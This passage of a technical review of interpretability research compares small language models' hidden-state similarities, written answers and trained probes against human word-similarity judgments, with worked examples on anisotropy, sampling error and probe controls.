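Guessing would score 0.50, and human choices agreed with the majority 82% of the time on average. OpenELM-450M, the best base model, matched the human figure. Most small base models came close, including Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, both at 0.79. Most also beat the 0.74 scored by the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which are human ratings of how strongly people experience each word through their senses and actions. Parameter count made no consistent difference, since OpenELM-3B scored lower than OpenELM-270M and the four Qwen base models scored nearly the same.

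These results make it less likely that base models produced poor maps in the forced-choice tests of Studdiford and colleagues because they lack knowledge of which words belong together. Some of the triplets are very easy, though. In one, the choice is whether watermill or "fingerlike" is closer to waterwheel, and in another, whether pear or merchandise is closer to fruit. An overall score of 0.80 doesn't show how well a model does when both options are plausible. Comparing the models with fixed word vectors such as fastText would help show how much of the score requires a language model, but Linhardt and colleagues don't include this comparison.

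The written answers in the last column come only from the tuned models. Linhardt and colleagues asked which of two words was closer in meaning, told the model to reply with exactly one of them, and averaged over three random orderings of the options. The smallest Qwen and Llama models scored slightly below chance, but only 4% and 1% of their replies were invalid, so formatting explains little of the failure. For OpenELM, the score shows only that the models didn't follow the format. The ordering mattered because, as a result of how the dataset was built, people preferred the first-listed option in 70% of the triplets. A model that always picked the first word in the original order would have scored 0.70 regardless of what the words meant. This can't inflate the scores from hidden states, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order.

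### The human score and the kind of mistake

A model can score above the human figure of 0.82, and would reach 1.00 if it always matched the majority. If 14 out of 17 people choose bus, for example, 82% of the human choices for that triplet agree with the majority, but a model that chooses bus scores 1. A model at 0.82 does about as well as a typical rater, but it can make different mistakes. People disagree with the majority mainly where opinion is divided, while a model can choose wrongly on a triplet where nearly everyone agrees.

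One such triplet is cat with the options rat and meow, for which the base models chose rat but people strongly preferred meow. Linhardt and colleagues tentatively suggest that people sometimes choose by association where models choose by type. This would fit with next-token training, which favours words that can replace each other. Spelling could also affect the results. For hanger with the options hangar and garter, the hidden states of all tuned models favoured the option that a large majority of people rejected.

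"Closer in meaning" can refer to similarity or relatedness, so a model whose states consistently reflected similarity would be marked wrong wherever most people chose an associated word. A better test would label each triplet by how each option relates to the anchor and report accuracy separately for each type of triplet. Triplets with one similar option and one merely associated option would show which kind of closeness the states reflect.

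Linhardt and colleagues also tested whether a clear preference in the hidden states goes with agreement among people. For each triplet, they calculated an agreement score

a = |votes for b − votes for c| / all votes

and a distance ratio c, which is the smaller cosine distance divided by the larger one, where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. A vote of 14 to 3 gives an agreement of 11/17, or 0.65. If the options lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.8 from the anchor, the ratio is 0.25, a clear preference. At distances of 0.50 and 0.55 it is 0.91, which is almost a tie. The test statistic is the correlation between a and 1 − c across all triplets.

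This correlation stayed below 0.4 in every model, so the strength of the preference accounts for less than 16% of the variation in agreement. Noise in the votes explains part of the shortfall. With 17 raters and a true preference of 80%, the observed share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a model that perfectly matched the true preferences would have a correlation below 1. Models with higher choice accuracy also tended to do better on this measure, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.93 for base models.

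Other evidence suggests that small differences in cosine correspond only weakly to finer human judgments. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as robin for bird, with the cosine between the item and the category's center. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation was 0.30 in one of six comparisons and below 0.10 in the other five.

### Sampling error and the best layer

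The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N triplets is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For p = 0.80 and N = 2,539, the standard error is 0.008, so a 95% interval extends about 0.016 in each direction. The interval should be slightly wider because the same words appear in several triplets, so the results aren't fully independent.

When two models judge the same triplets, only the triplets that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If these make up 15% of the triplets, the difference has a standard error of about √(0.15 / 2,539), or 0.008. The gap of 0.04 between OpenELM-450M and Llama-3.2-1B is then too large to be due to chance, and the gap of more than 0.10 between these models and Qwen certainly is too. The gap of 0.01 between OpenELM-450M and OpenELM-1.1B could easily be due to chance.

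Reporting the best layer inflates every score a little. A model with 24 layers gives 72 accuracies, three per layer. If the true accuracy were 0.80 everywhere and the errors were independent, the highest of the 72 would average about 0.82. Neighbouring layers get mostly the same triplets wrong, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be as large as many of the differences between models. Choosing the layer using half of the triplets and reporting its accuracy on the other half would avoid this inflation.

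The layer profiles also differ between model families. In the base version of OpenELM-1.1B, accuracy rises almost steadily until the last third of the layers. The base version of Gemma2-2B has two peaks, and instruction tuning flattens this pattern. Linhardt and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose until the later layers. The hidden states of words therefore change position relative to each other from layer to layer, even with no surrounding text to interpret. The useful layers are later here than in the work on ambiguous words, so a researcher can't assume that the best layer for one task is the best for another.

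Within a layer, the running total gave the most stable accuracy and often the highest. When another reading was better, it was usually the output of a single attention step. An isolated peak like this is more likely to be due to chance than a high score shared by several neighbouring layers is.

### A direction shared by all hidden states

Hidden states often point in similar directions whatever the word, which researchers call anisotropy. This makes cosine similarity high for almost any two inputs. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the average cosine similarity between unrelated questions exceeded 0.90 in several Qwen models.

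A shared direction can also change which option is closer. Suppose the anchor is (10, 1), the options are (10, 3) and (11, 0), and the average over the whole vocabulary is (10, 0). The cosine between the anchor and (10, 3) is 103 / (√101 × √109), or 0.982. For (11, 0) it is 110 / (√101 × 11), or 0.995, so the second option is closer. Subtracting the average gives an anchor of (0, 1) and options of (0, 3) and (1, 0). The first option now has a cosine of 1 and the second a cosine of 0, so the first is closer.

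The reason is that a large shared part changes what cosine measures. Let μ be the average, and let u(a) and u(b) be the parts of two hidden states at right angles to it. If μ is much longer than the rest of each vector, then

1 − cos(a, b) ≈ |u(a) − u(b)|² / (2|μ|²)

The raw cosine therefore ranks options by how far apart these parts are. In the example, the anchor's part is 1 and the options' parts are 3 and 0, so the distances are 2 and 1 and the second option is closer. After centring, cosine compares only directions, and the first option has the same direction as the anchor but three times the length.

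Subtracting the average vector (mean-centring) is different from subtracting an average cosine. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts the average cosine of unrelated pairs from its scores, which makes models easier to compare. In a triplet, this subtracts the same number from both options' scores, so it can't change which option is chosen.

The effect of centring depends on the measurement. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested it on a score for whether inputs in different languages have the same neighbours. Centring changed each model's highest score by at most 0.010 for individual words, but by as much as 0.127 for whole sentences. The largest sentence-level changes were in the models with the most uneven states, Qwen3-14B and SmolLM3.

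### A possible reason for the low Qwen and Minitron scores

Qwen models are strongly anisotropic, but a single average shared by all the states can't fully explain why their base versions scored only 0.66 or 0.67 on the three-terms test. Linhardt and colleagues had already subtracted that average by centring the states at each layer, which improved accuracy slightly in most cases.

Another candidate is the position of the word. Many models place a special start token before any text, but Qwen models don't, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). A single-token word given alone to a base Qwen model is therefore the first token the model processes. Peng and colleagues tested what happens to the first token by removing the start token from Llama 3.1 8B. The first token can only take in information from itself, so the model can detect its position. Within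 two layers, its state became very long and pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the token was. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in Qwen3-4B at layer 7. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) also reports that models trained without a start token give the first token this special role whatever it is.

Centring wouldn't solve the problem if some words have one token and others have several. Suppose the states of single-token words all lie near a very long vector v, while the final tokens of longer words lie near w. If a share p of the words have one token, the average is pv + (1 − p)w. Subtracting it leaves

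single-token words: (1 − p)(v − w)

longer words: −p(v − w)

plus a small part specific to each word. These two vectors point in opposite directions. The cosine would be close to 1 for two words of the same type and close to −1 for words of different types, so an anchor with one token would be matched with an option with one token, regardless of meaning.

This would also change how to read the effect of instruction tuning. Accuracy in Qwen-2.5-0.5B rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with tuning, and Linhardt and colleagues conclude that tuning brought the model's states closer to human judgments. But they gave the base models each word by itself and the tuned models each word inside a chat template, where other tokens come first, so the improvement could come from the template. In families that do use a start token, such as Llama, the word never comes first in either version, and tuning made little difference.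 In Gemma-2-2B, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found the extremely large values only when the start token was present.

This remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies tests it on triplets and none of the work on first tokens covers Minitron, whose base versions scored even lower than Qwen's. Some results may also count against it. Two reasoning models based on Qwen-Math, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, scored only 0.64 and 0.71 from their hidden states. If they too received the words inside a chat template, the words' position can't explain these scores, although the models' training on mathematics might. The good scores of Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 would also need explaining if those models read the words without a start token.

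A simple test would be to give base Qwen each word after the same short phrase, give tuned Qwen the word alone, and check whether the less accurate model becomes the more accurate one. Scoring triplets separately by the number of tokens in each word would show whether the model matches words by length instead of meaning.

### Hidden states read after a definition

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, derived concept vectors from definitions instead of isolated words. They gave base models a few definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defines, then a new definition and an arrow. They took the second-to-last layer's hidden state at the final arrow as the concept's vector. For example, the definition "Earth's natural satellite" gives a vector for "moon" without the word appearing.

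With 72 solved examples, these vectors in the base model LLaMA3-70B had a rank correlation of 0.776 with the human similarity ratings in SimLex-999, while fastText's was 0.464. Xu and colleagues then used THINGS, the database of everyday objects, where people had chosen the odd one out of three pictures. The model's answer was the item left over after pairing the two closest vectors. It matched 52.4% of individual human choices, compared with 43.5% for fastText and 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree, no method could have matched more than about 67.7% of choices. LLaMA3-70B covered a little over half the distance between guessing and this limit. It failed most often when people had chosen by colour, which the model could not see.

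The study also shows that cosine isn't always the best measure. Xu and colleagues compared it with rank correlation, which replaces each entry with its rank within the vector before correlating the two vectors. For example, (1, 2, 100) and (2, 1, 100) have a cosine of 0.9999 because the third entry outweighs the others, but their ranks, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), have a correlation of 0.5. With 48 solved examples, switching from cosine to rank correlation raised the model's agreement with SimLex-999 from 0.705 to 0.771, and with MTurk-771, a set of relatedness ratings, from 0.668 to 0.755. For fastText the two measures gave almost the same results, so the improvement seems to come from the geometry of the hidden states. Rank correlation could also be computed for the three-terms triplets from the states already recorded.

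This evidence is indirect for small models because the comparisons with human judgments are for LLaMA3-70B. Xu and colleagues tested 67 models on supplying the right word for a definition, and larger models generally did better. Models that did well also arranged the concepts more like LLaMA3-70B, while Qwen2-0.5B had notably low agreement with it. A small model might also fail here because it can't work out the concept from the definition, even if it has a good vector for the word itself. Definitions also often name the category of the thing they define, so if the definitions of car and bus both contain "vehicle", some of the closeness between their vectors may come from the prompt rather than from what the model had learned.

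### Comparing the neurons that respond to a concept

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) measured closeness by finding neurons that respond to a particular concept, rather than by using the distance between hidden states. A neuron is a single unit that computes one number for each token. For each concept, they used the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate 400 sentences containing it and 1,000 sentences for other concepts. If a neuron's activity separated the two sets well enough, they counted it as an expert for that concept. The method was later named ExpertLens.

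The closeness of two concepts is then the overlap between their sets of experts, A and B:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If "car" has 300 expert neurons and "road" has 200, and they share 100, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25. In a triplet task, the choice would be the option with the larger overlap, although Fedzechkina and colleagues tested only pairs.

The human ratings covered 1,000 word pairs from MEN, a collection that Ranjan describes as measuring relatedness. In the base model Pythia-70M, the rank correlation between expert overlap and the ratings was 0.70. It was 0.77 in Pythia-1B and 0.79 in Pythia-12B, while people's agreement with each other was 0.84. Even the smallest model therefore contains a lot of information about relatedness. The 0.70 depends on a loose criterion for what counts as an expert. With stricter criteria, Pythia-70M had so few experts that many pairs shared none, and its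 correlation fell behind those of the larger models.

The cosine between final-layer states for the same word pairs had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the ratings. Each set of experts draws on 400 sentences about the concept, while the cosine uses the final-layer state for a single word. Because the input and the layer both differ, the low correlation doesn't show that hidden states contain little information about relatedness. Peng and colleagues also note that Pythia has no start token, so if the words were given alone, their position could have lowered the correlation, as it may have for Qwen. A fairer comparison would take hidden states from the same 400 sentences, average them for each concept, centre them and test every layer.

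The expert neurons have a confound of their own. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that sentences about cats often mention dogs, so two concepts could share experts because the sentences generated for them share other words. Testing how well the number of shared words alone predicts the human ratings would show how much of the 0.70 depends on the model being tested.

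## Whether a model's answers match its own hidden states

On the three-terms triplets, the hidden states of small instruction-tuned models agreed with people much more often than the models' written answers did. Linhardt and colleagues compared both with human choices, but measuring how well a model's answers match its own hidden states requires comparing the two directly. Two sets of choices that each agree with the human majority on 80% of triplets could still differ from each other on as many as 40%.

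### Correlating two tables of similarities

Answers are words and hidden states are long lists of numbers, so researchers can't compare them entry by entry. In representational similarity analysis, they turn each into a table of similarities between the same pairs of concepts and correlate the two tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method's use in neuroscience, where researchers compare brain activity with computational models or behaviour.

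Suppose a model picks four associated words for each of four nouns. For car it picks driver, wheel, engine and traffic; for bus, driver, wheel, engine and ticket; for road, driver, traffic, bridge and map; and for spoon, soup, fork, bowl and kitchen. If each noun has a row with a 1 for every word picked for it and a 0 for every other word, the cosine between two rows is the number of shared picks divided by four. The second column below gives made-up cosines between the nouns' hidden states.

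| Pair | Similarity from answers | Similarity from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| car, bus | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| car, road | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| bus, road | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| car, spoon | 0 | 0.10 |
| bus, spoon | 0 | 0.20 |
| road, spoon | 0 | 0.10 |

With x for the first column of numbers, y for the second, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 0.40 / √(0.50 × 0.375) = 0.92

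Even with a correlation this high, the two tables can disagree on a triplet. With road as the anchor, the answers put car closer than bus, while the hidden states put bus closer. The three pairs with spoon also inflate the correlation, because almost any sensible measure would give them low values. Without them, it falls to 0.72.

### Forced choice and free association

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera and colleagues applied this analysis to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected over 17.5 million responses.

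In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word with 16 other nouns and had to pick the two "most similar or closely related" to it. Each cue came with 313 such lists, which together contained each of the other nouns exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and gave five single-word associates. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue with random sampling, so both tasks produced a similar number of responses per cue, at most 626 for forced choice and 630 for free association.

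The researchers then counted how often the model gave each response j to each cue i and converted the counts into weights:

weight(i, j) = max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))])

If a model picks "thing" as often for car as for any other cue, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. This reduces the influence of words that a model picks for almost everything. The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows of weights. Car and bus can score as similar when the model picks the same words for both, even if it never picks bus for car.

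The researchers used four methods to get a vector for each noun from the model's hidden states. The first averaged the noun's hidden states over 50 sentences from the web. The other three took its hidden state from a question such as "What is the meaning of the word car?", from the forced-choice instructions without the list of options, and from the free-association instructions. The researchers mean-centred the vectors and calculated the correlation at every layer, using a sample of 500,000 pairs of nouns.

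Averaged over models and layers, the correlation between forced-choice answers and hidden states rose from 0.346 with the web sentences to 0.463 with the forced-choice instructions. For free-association answers, it rose from 0.140 to 0.199. The question about meaning gave intermediate correlations of 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Using the same instructions for the answers and the hidden states doesn't seem to explain the increase, since hidden states from the free-association instructions also had a correlation of 0.46 with forced-choice answers. The hidden states' correlation with fastText, which involves no instructions, also rose, from 0.15 to 0.21. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences blurs a word's vector by mixing its senses and topics.

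The next table gives the averages over all four ways of extracting the vectors. It also shows neighbour overlap, the share of a word's nearest neighbours in the hidden states that are also its nearest neighbours by the other measure. The consensus is the average similarity of two words in the hidden states of the seven other models.

| Compared with the model's hidden states | Mean correlation | Overlap, 5 nearest | Overlap, 200 nearest |
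|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced-choice answers | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| fastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free-association answers | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.43 means the forced-choice table accounts for about 18% of the variation in the hidden-state table. The answers and the hidden states share only about one of a word's five nearest neighbours, or 20%, though this is far more than the 0.1% expected by chance. These figures are averages, and the models differ widely. The forced-choice correlation was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions but only 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with the web sentences.

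### Why forced choice recovers more

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to its fuller table of responses. A forced-choice row has about 610 usable picks across 4,999 possible words, so about 12% of its entries are filled. In free association, a model gave an average of only about 22 different words per cue, out of some 18,600 it used across all cues, so about 0.1% of the row is filled.

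In free association, two cues with 22 different words each usually have none in common, so their similarity is 0 whether they are slightly related or unrelated. With forced choice, even two random sets of 610 picks would share about 74 words, so the overlap can rise or fall gradually with the closeness of the cues. Many of the lists contain no good match, but the model still has to choose the two least distant words, which gives information about weak relations that free association hardly ever reveals. When the researchers compressed the tables to a few hundred dimensions, free association matched the hidden states better and forced choice hardly changed, as expected if sparse data had caused much of the gap between the two methods.

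The two tasks also use different questions, and the first words a cue brings to mind need not be the ones most similar or related to it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question from that of the response format. Keeping the lists of 16 but asking which two words the cue brings to mind first would separate them.

### Structure shared across models

Other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states much better than its own answers did. Schiekiera and colleagues used a regression to predict the similarity of two words in one model from their similarities in fastText, BERT and the consensus. They fitted it on 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs made from the remaining 20%, so every test word was new. The mean R² was 0.569 without the model's answers and 0.587 with its answers from both tasks. Free association alone added 0.002. Forced choice alone added 0.022,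 slightly more than both tasks together, which can happen because an extra predictor can worsen predictions on new words.

These gains measure what the answers add to the other predictors. The gain of 0.022 greatly understates how much information forced-choice answers contain about the hidden states, because the consensus already supplies most of it. If every model places car near bus, one model's answer that they are related adds little to the prediction.

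The consensus also has a measurement advantage because it averages finely graded similarities over about 250 layers of other models, whereas a forced-choice response records only two picks, not how close the other 14 words were. The models also read the nouns in the same prompts, so if a prompt affected all models in the same way, that would raise the consensus without being part of the words' meanings.

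The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper and wider networks can score as more similar simply because of their size. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, agreement on which items are neighbours remained, but most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can make this convergence disappear when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so they consider the question open.

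This dispute is about whether models become more alike as they improve, which doesn't affect the consensus result. Shuffling the words in one of the tables would give an expected correlation of zero, so 0.74 reflects real agreement about pairs of words. It is less clear whether small base models share the same structure. Xu and colleagues, for instance, found that Qwen2-0.5B agreed poorly with a 70-billion-parameter model.

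If a small model's hidden states predict its answers on triplets, an experimenter should check, as a control, whether another model's hidden states predict them equally well. If they do, the match may only show that both models have learned the same common meanings. The most informative triplets are those where the two models' hidden states predict different answers, because answers that depend on a model's own hidden states should match the prediction from those states.

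Each model's forced-choice answers are distinctive. From a word's similarities to 1,000 other words, a classifier identified which of the eight models had produced the answers with 99.96% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. Some of this could come from answering habits unrelated to how the hidden states arrange concepts. The regression is better evidence of a link to the hidden states, because adding forced choice improved predictions for every model. However, the average gain fell to 0.004 without mean-centring.

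The study by Schiekiera and colleagues is correlational and includes no small models or base models. They acknowledge that even a close match wouldn't prove that the hidden states cause the answers, and they propose editing the hidden states to test whether they do.

### Why hidden states can fit people when answers don't

The gap on the three-terms triplets may exist because a small model can't handle the question. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) treats judging language as an extra task beyond having the knowledge being tested, which would explain why prompting works better in larger models. Consistent with this, Hu and Levy got better results from comparing probabilities directly than from prompting.

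A second possibility is that the relevant information reaches the hidden states but the model doesn't use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of trials that a model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap in small base models. They tested whether models could identify who is to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The base Qwen3-0.6B answered 59% of the items correctly, while the best probe reached 94%. A readout that applied the model's own output vectors to the hidden states of earlier layers reached 71%. For the base Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 57% for the answers, 81% for the probe and 69% for the readout. However, there were only 48 items, and Lu and colleagues reported the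 best layer for both the probe and the readout, which inflates those scores. When they tested the probes on verbs that weren't in the training data, much of the success on sentences like the example turned out to depend on recognising the verb in the smaller models.

Cosine similarity may also pick up structure that the model doesn't use when it answers. Suppose each hidden state has one entry of +10 or −10 for the topic and another of +1 or −1 for a property that decides the answer. Cosine then depends almost entirely on the topic, even if that entry has no effect on the output. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network with this kind of imbalance. It learned to output both an easy and a hard classification, but the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variation in its last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant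 and Saxe (2025) prove for a simple class of networks that two networks can compute the same function with different similarity tables. The tables reflect the function reliably only if something in the training forces a particular solution.

### A test that separates the explanations

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared a model's answer, its answer margin and a probe on the same items. They gave the tuned Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" to all of them.

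They scored the margin and the probe by how often a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranked above a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would score 0.50, the margin scored 0.887, and the probe scored 0.964. Most of the information had therefore reached the model's output probabilities, but "yes" was always more probable than "no". Moving the margin's threshold from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and giving the model four solved examples raised it to 81.4%. The base version of the model had the same problem. Its margin scored 0.91, but it answered "yes" to almost everything.

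Correcting the margin with meaningless text in place of the problem raised accuracy only to 55.9%, so if the test is adapted to triplets, a correction based on a neutral prompt may fail where one based on real items works. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B's margin scored 0.03 in one order of the options, meaning that it had the answers almost perfectly reversed. This is a reason to use the words themselves as options in a triplet test.

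For triplets, the equivalent of always answering "yes" is always picking the first option. An experimenter can average the margin over both orders of the options, and can train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which option people chose. If the averaged margin is accurate while the written answers are at chance, the errors come from the format or a preference for one position. If the margin is at chance but the probe predicts the choice for words it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains the right choice but the output doesn't express it.

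Results are hardest to interpret when the margin and the probe both fail and only the cosines between separately processed words agree with people's judgments. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin and the probe both failed on a task of following directions on a grid, scoring 0.54 and 0.58 on the longer paths, and concluded that there was no hidden answer to recover. For triplets, the prompt may not have made the task clear, so the experimenter should first try solved examples and other wordings. If these don't help, the model may not be using information about the words that it could use, or the cosines may reflect something it never uses. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would need to take a task that the model does answer well, change the part of the hidden states that the cosines depend on, and check whether the model's answers change.

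## Trained probes for relations between concepts

A trained probe learns from labelled examples which directions in a hidden state to use, whereas cosine similarity weights every direction equally. Part of the probe's score may therefore come from its own training and not from the language model.

### From a linear probe to a learned distance

A linear probe sorts hidden states into classes. It has a weight vector w(r) and a number b(r) for each class r, and gives a hidden state h the probability

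P(r | h) = exp(w(r) · h + b(r)) / Σₛ exp(w(s) · h + b(s))

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of −log P for the correct classes. The language model stays unchanged.

A linear probe can't compare two words whose vectors the model has computed separately. If it receives x for the first word and y for the second, its score is a sum f(x) + g(y), with one part for each word. Suppose the probe has to separate the antonym pairs hot–cold and big–small from the mismatched pairs hot–small and big–cold. Both sets have the same words in the same positions, so their total scores are equal:

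f(hot) + g(cold) + f(big) + g(small)

The probe therefore can't score both antonym pairs above both mismatched pairs. To solve this, either the probe has to multiply the two vectors together, or the model has to read both words in one text, so that a single hidden state can contain information about both.

A learned distance multiplies the vectors. Hewitt and Manning introduced one in 2019 to look for grammatical structure, and *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) gives its formula:

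d(x, y) = |B(x − y)|²

Hewitt and Manning trained the matrix B so that d matched the number of steps between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree. Each row of B measures the difference between the vectors along one direction. Together, the rows define a subspace that may use only part of the original representation, as *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) points out. If B is the identity matrix, d is the ordinary squared distance.

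For triplets, the probe can learn from choices instead of tree distances. With a as the anchor and b and c as the options,

P(b over c | a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[d(a, c) − d(a, b)]))

An ordinal embedding uses the same formula but can place each concept anywhere on its map. A probe has to calculate each position from the word's hidden state, so it can also make predictions for words it wasn't trained on. If a share q of raters chose b, the loss is

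−Σ [q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

summed over all triplets. Using the share instead of the majority choice lets the probe learn how divided people were.

The probe can also learn from odd-one-out answers. The human map in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* comes from a model in which the probability of choosing a pair as the most similar of the three possible pairs is proportional to exp(s), where s is the pair's similarity. If only the two pairs containing the anchor are allowed, the probability becomes a logistic function of the difference between their similarities. Replacing s with −d gives the formula for triplets.

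The invented vectors from earlier are car = (2, 1, 2), bus = (2, 2, 1) and road = (−1, 2, 2). With B as the identity matrix, the squared distance from car is 2 for bus and 10 for road, so the probability of bus is 1 / (1 + e^−8), or 0.9997. If every rater chose road because cars drive on roads, the loss is 8.0. If training then reduces the weight on the first entry from 1 to 0.2 and leaves the other weights at 1, the squared distance to bus is still 2, but the squared distance to road falls to 9 × 0.04 + 1 = 1.36. The probability of road rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.42, with the hidden states unchanged.

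Expanding the difference of distances shows a possible weakness:

d(a, c) − d(a, b) = |Bc|² − |Bb|² + 2(Ba) · (Bb − Bc)

The first two terms don't depend on the anchor, so the probe can learn to score some words higher as options regardless of the question. An experimenter should therefore measure how well the probe performs without the anchor, as with answer margins.

Linhardt and colleagues, who used untrained cosines, suggest training the model on triplets to make its hidden states more human-like. A probe is a smaller step, because it tests whether the model's existing states can predict human choices.

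### Ruling out simpler explanations

The probe should be tested on words it didn't see in training. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, describe an experiment on BERT by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe had to recognise hypernyms, which are more general terms, such as animal for dog. Its accuracy was above 0.90 when the more specific word had appeared in its training data, but below 0.60 when both words were new. The high score therefore came mostly from learning about particular words. Cao and colleagues also keep forms such as "leg" and "legs" on the same side of the split between training and test data.

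This safeguard leaves few triplets for testing. If an experimenter randomly assigns 80% of words to training and 20% to testing, all three words of a triplet fall in the training set with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and in the test set with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Of the 2,539 triplets that Linhardt and colleagues used, about 1,300 would remain for training and about 20 for testing. The experimenter would have to discard the rest or collect new judgments for triplets made entirely from test words. *From Associations to Activations* also tested on new nouns, and it computed the average vector for centring from the training words alone, so the test words couldn't influence it.

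Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), giving each word a random but fixed label. They define selectivity as the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. In part-of-speech tagging, linear and bilinear probes were about as accurate as probes with several layers, but more selective. Wang and colleagues draw the random labels from the real label distribution, so that both probes can benefit equally from guessing common labels. For triplets, an experimenter could keep the human answers but give each word another word's hidden state.

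A low control score is less informative when the test words are new. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each known word's label and guesses the most frequent label for any other word. When the training and test sets share no words, the table doesn't help, so a triplet control should score 50%. A clearly higher score suggests that information has leaked from the training data.

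The control score also depends on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes did much worse on random labels when they used hidden states from an untrained model instead of a trained one. A trained model may keep words more distinct, which makes their random labels easier to memorise. Subtracting the control score could therefore penalise a model for a useful property.

An untrained model can serve as a baseline. It has the same architecture as the trained model and splits words into the same tokens, but its weights are random. If probes score the same on both models, training on text didn't produce the result. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to distinguish moral from neutral sentences in the base model OLMo-2 1B. Average accuracy was 0.51 before the model's training, which is chance level,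 and 0.97 after 5,000 training steps.

As with cosines, a comparison with fixed word vectors such as fastText's shows how much of the score requires a language model.

Finally, the experimenter should limit the size of B. Hidden states in GPT-2 have 768 entries, so a square B has 589,824 weights. With 64 rows, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), B still has 49,152 weights, far more than the 1,300 training triplets in the example above. Such a probe could probably fit shuffled answers as easily as real ones. Giving B one weight per entry reduces the total to 768, but B can then only rescale the entries, not combine them. To choose a size, the experimenter can compare several on a third set of words and use the test words only once.

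### Degree and type of relation

Antonyms show why the degree of relatedness has to be kept separate from the type of relation. If the anchor is *hot* and the options are *cold* and *spoon*, a good relatedness probe should rank *cold* as closer, so it has to place *hot* and *cold* near each other. *Warm* is also close to *hot*, so the probe's distances may not show that *cold* is the opposite of *hot* and *warm* is not.

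Distances also ignore order. The distance from dog to animal equals the distance from animal to dog, so it can't show that animal is the more general term. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes the same point about grammar, noting that squared distances aren't designed to represent the presence, type and direction of a relation together.

A probe for the degree of relatedness and a probe for its type can give different results on the same hidden states. According to Cao and colleagues, Limisiewicz and Mareček accurately predicted how far apart two words are in WordNet's hierarchy of kinds from about 20 dimensions of BERT's hidden states. That distance measures degree, but only of similarity by kind. The two words in each pair came from the same sentence, so the probe may have relied on information that BERT had already combined from both.

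### Relation types in three base models

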